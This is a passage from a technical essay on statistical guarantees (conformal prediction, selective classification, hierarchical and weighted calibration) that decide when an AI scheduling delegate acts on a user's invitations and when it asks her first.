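A designer might try to increase the share of singletons, because it is in the denominator. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a score called SOCOP to do this. They derived it by minimising the probability of a set with more than one option plus λ times the average set size, where the designer chooses λ. Most earlier scores aim only for a small average set. If λ is 0, only singletons matter, and every set contains either the top option alone or all the options. As λ grows, the method approaches "least ambiguous sets", which use the simple score from the recipe above.

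The scores were tested on MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every method below had a set coverage of 95%, and too few sets were empty to matter, so the formula gives a limit on the error rate from each reported share of singletons.

| Score | Average set size | Singletons | Errors among singletons, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS, a widely used score | 2.60 | 22.1% | 22.6% |
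| Least ambiguous sets | 2.43 | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 41.3% | 12.1% |
| Singletons only (λ = 0) | 2.63 | 45.6% | 11.0% |

The falling limits are not evidence that the acts became safer. In the last row, larger sets contain all four options and never miss, so all the misses are among the singletons, and their actual error rate is 11.0%. Least ambiguous sets can also miss when they contain two or three options, so their singletons may well be wrong less often than 11%. The new score is useful because it lets a system act more often for the same total number of misses, but the system's acts may still be wrong one time in nine even though its sets are right 95% of the time.

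When the only options are accepting and declining, the new score usually doesn't change the prediction sets, because every value of λ ranks the predictor's mistakes in the same order, by how confident it was. If the predictor is wrong often enough for the threshold to fall on one of those mistakes, as it would be for a predictor that is right 85% of the time, every λ produces the same sets.

### Coverage for the selected cases

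A more direct repair is to calibrate on cases like the ones the delegate acts on. Jin and Ren's method guarantees coverage conditional on selection, meaning that among the cases a rule selects, the set contains the true answer with the stated probability. Suppose the delegate gets a preliminary set containing only "accept". It checks whether each calibration invitation would also have produced a set with only one answer if it had been the new one. The invitations that pass form a reference set, and the delegate computes a new threshold from their scores alone. The new invitation is again exchangeable with those in the reference set, so the rank argument applies as before.

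The method requires exchangeability and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases. "Act if the preliminary set is a singleton" meets the second requirement, but "Act if the last five guesses were right" does not, because it depends on which cases came last.

A delegate selects an invitation because the preliminary set contains only "accept", but the recalibrated set may also contain "decline". The delegate should then ask. Acting only when one reply remains is a second selection, though, and the guarantee covers only the first. By the earlier arithmetic, if 80% of the selected invitations keep a single reply, at most 5/80, or 6.25%, of the acts are wrong. Recalibration also uses few cases. If a quarter of Ana's 20 calibration invitations pass the selection, there are only five scores, so at 95% the set would always contain both replies and the delegate would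 always ask.

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) avoids the second selection by choosing the cases and building the sets together. The designer defines which sets are informative, for instance those with at most one option. The paper's procedure, InfoSP, reports only informative sets and controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the correct option. It uses a stricter error level when it reports fewer sets. If the target rate is 5% and the delegate wants to act on 40 of 100 invitations, InfoSP builds each set at an error level of 5% × 40/100, or 2%. At that level, the whole batch of 100 has at most 2 expected misses, which is 5% of 40. InfoSP reports as many sets as it can while keeping them all informative at the error level required for that number. A variant,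 InfoSCOP, first uses part of the calibration sample to discard cases unlikely to yield informative sets, so that the correction for the remaining cases is milder.

This procedure works for a batch, but invitations arrive one at a time. With a single case, the correction is 1/1, so the procedure returns the ordinary set. Jin and Ren point out that the false coverage rate is then the probability that the method selects the case and the set misses the true answer, which any ordinary prediction set already keeps below the error level. A delegate that acts on a quarter of invitations could still be wrong on 20% of that quarter. To use the correction, it could save up a week's invitations and answer them together on Friday, if the senders can wait that long.

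### Bounding the error rate directly

A designer can also limit the error rate without using prediction sets. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts with a trained predictor and any measure of its confidence. The user sets a maximum error rate for the cases acted on and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. For a given confidence threshold, the method counts the predictor's errors on the calibration cases where it would have acted. It then calculates an upper bound, which is the true error rate at which the probability of making that many errors or fewer would be δ. The threshold passes if this bound is within the user's limit. Suppose a predictor would have acted on 200 calibration cases and made 4 errors, an observed error rate of 2%. With a δ of 10%, the upper bound is 4.0%, so the threshold passes a 5% limit.

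The method needs a correction when it tests several thresholds to find a safe one. Each test has a probability of up to δ of passing an unsafe threshold by luck. If a designer ran 20 independent tests on unsafe thresholds with a δ of 10%, the probability that at least one passed would be up to 88%. Tests on the same answers aren't independent, so the real probability is lower, but it can be well above 10%. A safe remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test uses a δ of 0.5%, which raises the upper bound for 4 errors in 200 to 6.2%, so the threshold that passed above now fails.

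Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the penalty by testing only a few thresholds, using a binary search that halves the range at every step. For m calibration cases they divide δ by log₂ m, rounded up, which is 13 for 5,000 cases. Early results determine which thresholds the search tests later, so a stricter correction would count every threshold it could have reached. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they calibrated on about 5,000 images with a δ of 0.1%. With an error limit of 1%, the classifier acted on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The method assumes independent draws, not just exchangeability.

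The designer can also fix a list of thresholds in advance, test the strictest first, and loosen one step at a time until a test fails. Each test can use the full δ, because the procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. But a strict threshold leaves few acted-on cases to count, so the first test may fail for lack of data.

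Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply confidence intervals of this kind to question-answering language models. Their theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds on a list fixed beforehand, but their experiments use the undivided δ and try every calibration score as a threshold. They cite the step-by-step search as justification, but their algorithm continues after a failed test and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, so neither the theorem nor the argument for the step-by-step search covers it. In most of their tests the error rate still stayed below the target. The exceptions came where thresholds were hard to find. On a set of commonsense questions with a 5% target, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13b in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the average error rate in those 14 was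 5.5%.

Even a correct version of the guarantee allows something similar, because it counts a calibration sample that yields no threshold as a success. Without a threshold the system never acts, so it is never wrong. If most samples yield no threshold, the thresholds from the rest can be unsafe far more often than δ suggests. δ may therefore understate the risk for a user whose delegate has just reported finding a threshold.

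Dong and Shinnou also compare two formulas for the upper bound, an exact binomial formula and a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality. The exact formula is better for small samples. On trivia questions with a 5% target, the simpler formula yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the exact formula yielded one in at least 66 splits for six of the seven.

### Controlling the average instead

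These bounds are cautious because they have to hold for nearly every calibration sample. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the error rate when acting be within the target on average over calibration samples. At a 5% target, its rule keeps a running total that falls by 0.05 for each correct act in the calibration data and rises by 0.95 for each wrong one. The rule then takes the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. The paper proves that this keeps the average error rate within the target under exchangeability, and reports that the rule accepted more answers than methods based on confidence intervals.

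The proof doesn't hold for that rule. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, gives an exact counterexample with independent data in which the rule exceeds its target. As the threshold loosens, the total drifts down with every correct act and jumps up with every error, so it can cross −1 several times. Taking the loosest passing threshold favours a dip that is due to luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) addresses the same obstacle. The standard theorem for controlling an average loss requires the loss to move in one direction as the threshold changes, but the error rate when acting can rise or fall. The paper therefore guarantees control only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, not for a user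 with 20 answers.

The 2026 repair starts with a threshold certified as safe on a separate sample, then loosens it to act on a limited number of additional cases. The limit depends on the margin, which is the acting rate multiplied by the gap between the target and true error rates. With a 5% target, a threshold that acts on 25% of cases and is wrong on 1% of those has a margin of 0.25 × 4%, or 1%, which allows about one more acted-on case per 100 calibration cases. A delegate that rarely acts has a small margin however accurate it is, and certification uses answers that could have gone to training.

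All of these methods control an error rate over everything the delegate acts on, so clear cases can still offset doubtful ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to judge each case by similar past cases. Three language models debate a question, and the system acts when a lower bound on their accuracy in the most similar past debates is high enough. The method assumes that accuracy differs little between similar cases, by an amount the designer can bound. Like Basu's, the main guarantee limits wrong acts as a share of all cases. Converting it into a limit on the error rate among cases acted on requires dividing part of the allowance by the share of cases acted on. The paper sets aside 3% for calibration failure, which adds 12 percentage points to the limit for a system that acts on a quarter of cases.

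### Few wrong acts or a short list

For yes-or-no invitations, a list that contains the right answer doesn't help Ana, because a list of both answers always contains it. She needs a limit on the assistant's wrong acts. A short list becomes useful when there are many options, such as twenty possible meeting times or a shelf of similar groceries.

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether such lists help people, in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 participants and three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, labelling the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants saw no list, some saw the model's top three options, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown the top three options on all three tasks. On the emotion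 task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

That is good evidence for lists as advice, but a delegate's user is in a different position. The participants were looking for an answer they didn't know, whereas Ana knows which meeting time suits her. A list could help her mainly by saving time, and the trial isn't evidence that it would. The participants could also choose an option outside the list, and a delegate should let its user do the same, since otherwise the user has to pick a wrong answer whenever the list omits the right one.

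Set coverage is the right guarantee for a system that shows the user every set and never acts. Once the delegate acts on the singletons, Ana sees only the larger sets. These are a selected group too, so their coverage can differ from the overall rate. Suppose 5 of her 100 sets omit her choice. If 25 sets are singletons and 1 of those omits it, the 75 larger sets contain her choice 94.7% of the time. If 50 sets are singletons and all of those contain it, the 50 larger sets contain her choice 90% of the time.

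Calibrating the two decisions separately makes more sense. A direct bound on the error rate can determine when the delegate acts, and a conformal set, calibrated on the kind of case the delegate asks about, can supply the options for its questions. The limits need not be equally strict, because a list without the right time only makes Ana scroll for a few seconds, while a wrong reply makes her miss a meeting.

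## How many answers from one user a guarantee needs

If a delegate has too few calibration answers, its prediction sets have to contain every option. Split conformal prediction uses the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores as its threshold. When n is too small, k is larger than n and no such score exists. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) then sets the threshold to infinity, so the set includes every option. This happens with fewer than 9 answers at a stated probability of 90%, fewer than 19 at 95%, and fewer than 99 at 99%. A delegate with eight calibration answers and a 90% target therefore asks about everything, however good its predictor is.

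Ana's 20 calibration answers are just enough for a 95% guarantee, but her most surprising answer determines the threshold. If the predictor once gave "accept" a probability of 97% and she declined, the delegate can act only when its confidence is above 97%. With 39 answers, the threshold becomes the second-largest score, so one odd answer has less effect.

### The coverage one user gets

The 95% is an average over calibration samples, so the threshold from Ana's own answers may have a true coverage above or below 95%. True coverage is the share of her future invitations whose sets would contain her choice. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives its distribution. When the cases are independent draws and no scores tie, true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and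 its average is k/(n + 1).

For a user with 9 answers and a 90% target, k is 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. True coverage is below 72% only if all nine scores fall in the lowest 72% of the scores this user would produce in the long run. The probability of that is 0.72 to the ninth power, or 5.2%. So if a company calibrates a delegate separately for each user from nine answers, about one user in twenty gets true coverage below 72%, although the average over users is 90%.

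| Stated set coverage | Fewest answers for an informative set | Users whose true coverage is below the stated level | One user in twenty is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 39% | 72% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 85% |
| 99% | 99 | 37% | 97% |

With 20 answers and a 95% target, Ana's true coverage has a 36% chance of being below 95% and a 5% chance of being below 86%. She can't tell from the calibration scores alone whether her coverage is below the target.

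Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues work on engineering models, for example of the pressure on an aircraft's surface, where data can be expensive. They propose a guarantee for the one predictor that a designer actually has. The designer chooses a minimum acceptable coverage and a level of confidence, and then looks for the smallest k at which the Beta distribution puts at least that much probability above the minimum. In their example with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the usual recipe leaves about 46% of predictors below 90% and about 10% below 86%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the designer has to use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to about 95%, and the sets get larger. (The search equation as printed would make the probability of falling short 95% instead of 5%, which contradicts the guarantee.)

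*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) already gave a guarantee of this form, with an exact binomial formula. The 2025 paper adds a search procedure and free software, and explains how to find the minimum coverage of an existing predictor and how many calibration cases to collect for a given minimum. The new guarantee stays meaningful for small samples, as the paper argues, but only if the designer accepts a lower minimum. A delegate needs 59 calibration answers to promise 95% coverage with 95% confidence and still be able to leave any option out of a set. With 20 answers, the highest minimum it can promise Ana at that confidence is 86%.

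### Certifying the replies a delegate sends

Ana's limit applies to wrong replies, and the arithmetic for them is almost the same. Vovk notes that his bound closely resembles the standard bound for a predictor's error rate on held-out data.

Suppose the designer fixes the confidence threshold before looking at the calibration answers, and the delegate would have been right every time it would have acted. If its true error rate were 5%, the probability of n correct acts in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So the designer needs 59 cases where the delegate would have acted, all of them correct, to certify with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%. Certifying 1% takes 299. If Ana's delegate would have acted on all 20 of her calibration invitations and been right each time, the designer could certify only that its error rate is at most about 14%.

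Even that is optimistic, because a delegate doesn't act on every case. If it would have acted on 12 of the 20, the certified error rate is 22%. If it acts on 60% of invitations, Ana would have to answer about 98 calibration invitations to get 59 that it acts on. One mistake among those raises the requirement from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. A delegate whose true error rate is 2%, well within her limit, has only a 30% chance of acting on 59 invitations without a mistake. If the designer tries 20 thresholds and divides the 5% risk among them, the guarantee requires 117 acted-on cases even when the delegate makes no mistakes.

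Ana could accept a lower confidence of 80%, and 32 acts without an error would then be enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%. But up to one in five delegates with a higher error rate could also pass the test.

A better way to use Ana's 40 answers is to train the predictor entirely on other people's data and keep all 40 for calibration. If the delegate acts in all 40 cases and makes no mistakes, this certifies an error rate of at most 7.2%. The certificate uses only Ana's answers, so it is valid even if she doesn't resemble the other users, as long as the designer doesn't change the predictor after seeing her answers. If the other users' data predict her answers poorly, the delegate will make more mistakes in calibration or act less often.

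### Calibrating on other users

To give any guarantee sooner, a delegate has to borrow calibration answers from other users as well. Pooling everyone's answers to compute a single threshold breaks exchangeability, because two answers from the same person tend to be more alike than answers from two different people. A few users with thousands of answers would also dominate the threshold.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat such data as randomly sampled in two stages, first a person from a population and then that person's answers. They distinguish predicting for a new person from predicting the next answer of someone already in the data. For someone already in the data, one valid method is to calibrate on that person's answers alone, with all the limits above. They also describe a method that uses other people's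 data as well to get smaller sets.

For a new person, they compare several methods:

- **Pooling** averages the users' distributions, so that each user counts equally however many answers they gave. Its coverage is right only in the limit of infinitely many users.
- **Subsampling once** draws one random answer from each user. These answers are independent draws from the population, so the ordinary conformal method applies, but most of the data goes to waste.
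- **Repeated subsampling** averages the results of many such draws. The theorem then guarantees only 90% for a 95% target, although coverage in practice is close to the target.
- **Double conformal** builds a set for each user and combines the sets. For a 95% interval it needs at least 79 users with 79 answers each, and it is more cautious than it needs to be.

Dunn and colleagues recommend pooling to anyone who can live without a finite-sample guarantee, and repeated subsampling to anyone who can't.

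*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) introduces hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses every answer and keeps the full guarantee. Each of the K calibration users gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that user's scores. The new user gets the remaining 1/(K + 1), and because that user's scores are unknown, the method treats them as infinitely large. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches the stated probability.

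If users are exchangeable with one another and each user's answers are exchangeable among themselves, the set contains the new user's choice with at least the stated probability. If no scores tie, the actual probability is at most 2/(K + 1) higher. At 95%, the method needs at least 19 calibration users, whereas the earlier method needed at least 19 answers from Ana. She can therefore have a guarantee before she has answered anything, but the method cannot use her answers once she starts giving them.

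### Using the new user's first answers

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) removed this drawback. Ana couldn't simply join the other users as one more user because her record stops at 40 answers, when the delegate needs a prediction, while theirs are as long as they happen to be. The new method gives her a record length borrowed from another user and treats the answers she hasn't yet given as missing.

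1. **Selection.** The method selects users who have given more answers than Ana. The version in the experiments keeps at most half of all users, choosing those whose records are closest to hers in length. The remaining users train a global predictor.
2. **Donated size.** The method picks one selected user at random as the donor. Ana's record now counts as having the donor's length, and the donor drops out of the calibration.
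3. **Local training.** Half as many answers as Ana has given, 20 in her case, go to a local predictor for her and for each remaining selected user. In the paper, the local predictor is just the average of those answers. The method mixes it with the global predictor, and the local share grows with the number of local answers. With 20 local answers and 30 users in global training, that share is 20/50, or 40%.
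4. **Quantile.** The method scores all the other answers. Each person has the same total weight, spread evenly over the places left in that person's record. Ana's missing answers count as infinitely large scores. The threshold is again the score at which the accumulated weight reaches the stated probability.

If the method selects ten users and the donor then leaves, the other nine and Ana each have a tenth of the weight. If the donor gave 50 answers, Ana's record has 30 places after local training, of which 20 are filled and 10 are missing. A third of her share, or 3.3% of the total weight, is then at infinity, which is within the 5% limit for a 95% set. If the donor gave 400 answers, 360 of her 380 places are missing, so 9.5% of the total weight is at infinity and the set contains every option. The restricted version therefore gives preference to donors with records about as long as hers.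 With 20 or more selected users, the problem disappears at the 95% level because Ana's whole share is at most 5%.

The theorem guarantees that the set contains the new user's next choice with at least the stated probability if the users are exchangeable, the number of answers a user gives is unrelated to what that user is like, and each user's cases are independent draws from one distribution. If Ana's record were complete, she would be interchangeable with the nine others, and the usual rank argument would apply. Replacing her missing scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, which can only add options to the set. The local predictor can be more elaborate than an average, as long as the method builds it by the same rule for every person.

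Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 reference groups of 21 observations each. At a 95% target, the earlier hierarchical method always gave infinitely wide intervals because it had only ten groups for calibration. The new method gave finite intervals once the new group had 14 observations. At a 90% target, both methods gave finite intervals, and the earlier method's had an average width of 33.5. The new method's average width shrank from 34.2 with no observations from the new group to 13.6 with 20, and its intervals contained the true value 89.3% of the time, which is within sampling error of the target. Most of the narrowing came from local training, without which the average width at 20 observations was 26.7.

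They also predicted incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey, using areas of California as the groups. The people were foreign-born adults aged 25 to 54 who worked at least 40 hours a week and had arrived in 2000 or later. Each of 1,000 trials used 20 reference areas and one new area, with a 90% target.

| Residents of the new area already observed | Average width of the income interval | Set coverage |
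|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

The earlier hierarchical method gave intervals that averaged $531,277 wide, regardless of how many residents of the new area were already in the data. Ordinary conformal prediction within the new area gave infinitely wide intervals until the data included 20 of its residents, when the average width was $211,223. Pooling gave narrower intervals, averaging $152,895, but they contained the true income only 88.2% of the time.

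This is good evidence that a few observations from the new group help a lot, but weaker evidence that the result would be useful to Ana. An interval of $175,000 is still very wide for one person's income. Both tests also involved predicting numbers, and neither measured how often a delegate predicting a yes or no would get a set with a single reply, which it would need in order to act.

### Whether delegates meet the assumptions

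The users are exchangeable only if Ana is like a random draw from the same population as the reference users. Early users of a delegate may be the developer's own staff, or people with unusually orderly calendars. If Ana runs a school, a threshold based on their answers can be wrong for her. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing reference users from people in similar jobs, but will then have fewer of them.

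The assumption about the number of answers is harder to defend, because the delegate's questions tend to make it false. A delegate asks when it is unsure, so it collects more answers from people who are hard to predict. The method calibrates on users with longer records than Ana's. If those users are harder to predict than she is, her threshold will be too cautious. But long records may also come from people whose calendars are full of routine meetings. In that case, the threshold will be too loose for her, and the delegate will act when it should ask.

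Mallick and colleagues tested violations of this assumption by making a group's size depend on its average response. With correlations of up to 0.75 in absolute value, coverage mostly stayed above the 90% target and never fell below 89.1%. However, they didn't test a link between a group's size and how predictable it is, which is more likely for a delegate. The earlier hierarchical method allows the number of answers to depend on the person. A developer using the new method can satisfy the assumption by asking every reference user the same number of questions, regardless of the delegate's confidence.

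One user's cases are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Ana's invitations arrive in series, and accepting one meeting can force her to decline another at the same hour. Her habits may change over time. The certificates based only on Ana's answers require independence too. If 40 of her 59 faultless acts were replies to the same weekly call, the 59 together are much weaker evidence about her other invitations than 59 unrelated replies would be.

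### A guarantee that averages over users

Even when every assumption holds, the hierarchical guarantees hold only on average across users. Suppose true coverage is 99% for 90 of 100 users and 59% for the other 10. The average is 95%, so a 95% guarantee is met, but the sets omit the right option 41% of the time for those ten users. They are likely to be the users whose choices least resemble everyone else's.

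Ana's own answers only partly protect her from this. Local training adapts the predictor to her, but the threshold depends mostly on other people's scores. If ten people are in the calibration, her scores have a tenth of the weight, so a run of surprising answers from her can raise the 95% threshold. Her share falls to 1% with 100 people, and her scores barely move the threshold. A larger pool therefore makes the average guarantee easier to achieve but gives an unusual user less influence over her own threshold.

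A developer could still use the pool to choose a starting threshold for a new user, then test it on that user's own answers. The test still requires 59 acts without a mistake for a 5% limit. Data from other people cannot reduce that number unless the developer assumes something about how much people differ.

### Why no method can promise coverage for each case

A guarantee for Ana alone also holds only on average, across her invitations. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Ana's delegate could likewise reach 95% with sets that always contain the right answer for work meetings and never contain it for evening events. She might reasonably want a 95% chance of a set with the right answer for each invitation, whatever its features.

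No useful method can guarantee that without assumptions about how her choices vary with those features. Vovk (2012) proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). When the prediction is a number, such a guarantee makes the interval infinitely long. When it is a choice among options, Vovk showed that each option must be in the set with at least the stated probability, whichever one she would choose. At 95%, "accept" and "decline" must each be in Ana's set at least 95% of the time, so both are in it at least 90% of the time. The delegate could then act on at most one invitation in ten, even if Ana's choices were perfectly predictable.

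A finite record of someone's answers cannot rule out an exception. Suppose Ana has accepted every past invitation, and a new one arrives from a particular client for Tuesday at 14:10. Someone who accepts everything except invitations exactly like this one would almost certainly have the same record. A method that must be right for both people has to keep both "accept" and "decline" in its prediction set.

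The result applies only to cases that have no chance of recurring exactly. If the same call comes every week with identical details, the delegate can calibrate on Ana's past answers to that call alone. Lee and colleagues also give a variant of their method that uses repeated answers to the same case. Its stronger guarantee gives better control over the miss rate in individual cases, but it produces wider sets when the underlying model is poorly calibrated. A delegate would rarely have the data for it, because people don't like answering the same question several times.

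This impossibility is different from the earlier problem of an unlucky calibration sample, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) distinguishes the two in its literature review. A designer can guard against an unlucky sample with the binomial calculation above.

### Guarantees for groups of cases

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to build sets at the 99.5% level. The sets then miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one such group, the misses are at most 5% of that group. But this takes at least 199 calibration answers and produces very large sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, for predictions of a number, no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

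The promise becomes achievable when the designer restricts which groups count. Lei and Wasserman divide the cases into regions of similar ones and guarantee coverage within each region, which is possible because a region can contain more than one past case. Vovk's version compares a new case only with calibration cases in the same category. In his example, a predictor is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and neither group would be happy with a stated error rate of 5%. The category can also be the answer itself. Ana's delegate could then guarantee 95% coverage separately for the invitations she would accept and for those she would decline.

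Barber and colleagues show that the impossibility can return if a group is defined as "invitations similar to this one" and the computer measures similarity. Suppose the delegate describes each invitation by a list of numbers, and the guarantee has to hold for every neighbourhood that contains enough cases. With 40 answers and 81 or more numbers per invitation, no method that relies only on exchangeability can improve on the crude solution. Language models commonly represent a text by hundreds of numbers, so a few broad categories chosen in advance are safer.

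At 95%, each category needs its own 19 calibration answers for an informative set, and its own 59 faultless acts to certify a 5% error rate. If Ana's 20 calibration answers divide evenly between work and private invitations, each category has only 10, so the delegate has to ask about everything. Separate guarantees for acceptances and refusals can require even more answers. If she declines one invitation in five, collecting 19 refusals takes about 95 answers.

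The categories don't all need the same error level. Vovk notes that a spam filter does much less harm by letting spam through than by blocking a real message, so a designer may want a different level for each. Ana might settle for 90% set coverage on internal meetings, which takes 9 calibration answers, and keep 95% for client meetings, which takes 19. That makes 28 answers, so her record of 40 would be enough if it included enough of each kind and the delegate learned to predict from other people's data.

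## Which guarantees hold when the user's circumstances change

Suppose Ana starts a new job, and her delegate still relies on the 40 answers she gave in her old one. The guarantees for prediction sets and error rates assume that her old answers and her next one are exchangeable. A new job can break that assumption in different ways.

The mix of invitations may change even though Ana would answer any particular invitation just as before. Clients sent one in ten of her invitations in the old job and send six in ten in the new one. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It breaks the assumption that old and new invitations come from the same distribution, but the probability of each answer, given the invitation, stays the same.

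The mix of Ana's answers may change. Suppose the new company copies its staff into many meetings that don't concern them, so she declines half of her invitations instead of a fifth. If the invitations she gives each answer to still look the same as before, this is label shift. It breaks the assumption that each answer is as common as before, so an invitation that could go either way is more likely than before to be one she declines.

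Ana may also answer the same invitation differently. In her old job she always went to the weekly status meeting, but in the new one she declines and leaves it to a deputy. This change, often called concept shift, breaks the assumption that the same invitation leads to the same answer, and the assistant cannot detect it from the invitation alone.

A change in the mix of invitations can break a guarantee on the average error rate, even if the delegate remains as accurate as before with each group of senders. Suppose 2% of its replies to colleagues and 20% of its replies to clients are wrong, and it answers the same share of each group's invitations without asking. When 10% of invitations come from clients, as before the change, 3.8% of its replies are wrong, which is within Ana's 5% limit. When 60% come from clients, as after the change, 12.8% are wrong.

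Chow's rule is more robust here because it applies to each invitation separately. If the delegate's probabilities are accurate for every kind of invitation, acting above 95% remains right whichever invitations arrive. The rule fails when the proportion of invitations Ana accepts changes. If she used to accept 80% and now accepts 50%, the odds that she will accept any given invitation fall to a quarter of what they were, so when the delegate reports 95%, the true probability is 83%.

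### When different invitations arrive

Weighted conformal prediction (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*) corrects for a change in the mix of invitations. It weights each kind of case by the likelihood ratio, which is its current frequency divided by its earlier frequency. For Ana, the ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, for invitations from clients and 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for the rest.

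Ordinary conformal prediction gives every score equal weight, while the weighted method gives each score a weight proportional to its likelihood ratio. The weights differ because, if someone shuffled Ana's old invitations together with one from the new job, a client invitation in the pile would be 13.5 times as likely as an internal one to be the newest. As in hierarchical conformal prediction, the method places the new invitation's own weight at infinity. It then sets the threshold at the lowest score where the accumulated weight reaches the target probability. If the ratios are correct, the set contains Ana's choice with at least that probability.

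Weighting the answers reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, estimates this size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Suppose the predictor learned from other people's data, so that all 40 of Ana's answers are available for calibration, and 4 of them concern clients. Those 4 carry 60% of the weight. The weights add up to 40 and their squares to about 151, so the effective sample size is 1,600/151, or about 10.6.

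A new client invitation has a weight of 6 out of a total of 46, so 13% of the weight is at infinity. This is more than 5%, so a 95% set contains both replies and the delegate asks. The delegate can still act on internal invitations, because each one's own weight is about 1% of the total. It would need about 114 of Ana's answers from her old job, instead of the usual 19, before a set for a client invitation could exclude either reply.

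*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the weighting to methods that control an average loss. The extension has a similar drawback, because its condition becomes harder to meet as the largest weight grows. Suppose the loss is the share of all invitations on which the delegate acts wrongly, the target is 5% and the largest weight is 6. The delegate then needs at least 119 answers, even if it can fall back on asking about everything.

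In practice the delegate has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which requires new invitations but no new answers. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it gives a case a 75% chance of being new, the weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of cases, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. This is encouraging, but the cases had only five features, and the shift had exactly the form assumed by one of the two classifiers they tried. Their finite-sample proof applies only when the ratio is known.

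Weighting can't help with invitations that had no chance of arriving before. If nobody at the old job ever asked Ana to speak at a conference, the ratio for such requests is infinite and the delegate has to ask. In the airfoil test, one classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, so the researchers capped the probability at 99% to avoid infinite weights.

If client invitations become more common but don't otherwise change, a separate guarantee for them still holds without any weighting. However, Ana has given only 4 answers about clients, which is too few for a separate guarantee at 95%.

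### When the mix of answers changes

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same weighting to label shift, with a ratio that depends on the answer. For Ana, each old acceptance has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each old refusal 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With 32 acceptances and 8 refusals, the effective sample size is 25.6.

The delegate doesn't know the new answer, so it tries each possible reply with that reply's weight. When it tries "decline", 2.5 out of 42.5, or 5.9% of the weight, is at infinity. Because this is more than 5%, a 95% set always contains "decline". When it tries "accept", only 1.5% of the weight is at infinity, so the set can exclude "accept". The delegate can therefore decline invitations in Ana's name but never accept one.

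The assistant can estimate what share of invitations Ana now declines without asking her for new answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an established method that uses how often a predictor has made each kind of mistake in the past. Suppose the predictor says "decline" for 90% of the invitations that Ana declines and for 5% of those she accepts. If it now says "decline" for 47.5% of invitations, she must be declining half of them. With only 8 past refusals, however, the 90% is a rough estimate.

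Calibrating separately for each answer avoids having to estimate the new mix of answers. Under label shift, the distribution of scores stays the same among the invitations Ana declines and among those she accepts. If the prediction sets contain the right reply for 95% of each group, they contain it for 95% of all invitations, whatever the mix. However, Ana's 8 refusals are too few for an informative set.

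### When Ana would answer differently

Reweighting old answers can't correct for a change in what Ana wants. Two versions of her could have the same 40 old answers and the same new invitations, even if one still goes to status meetings and the other declines them all. A delegate that guarantees 95% coverage for both versions has to include both replies in at least 90% of its sets for those meetings, as with guarantees for each single case.

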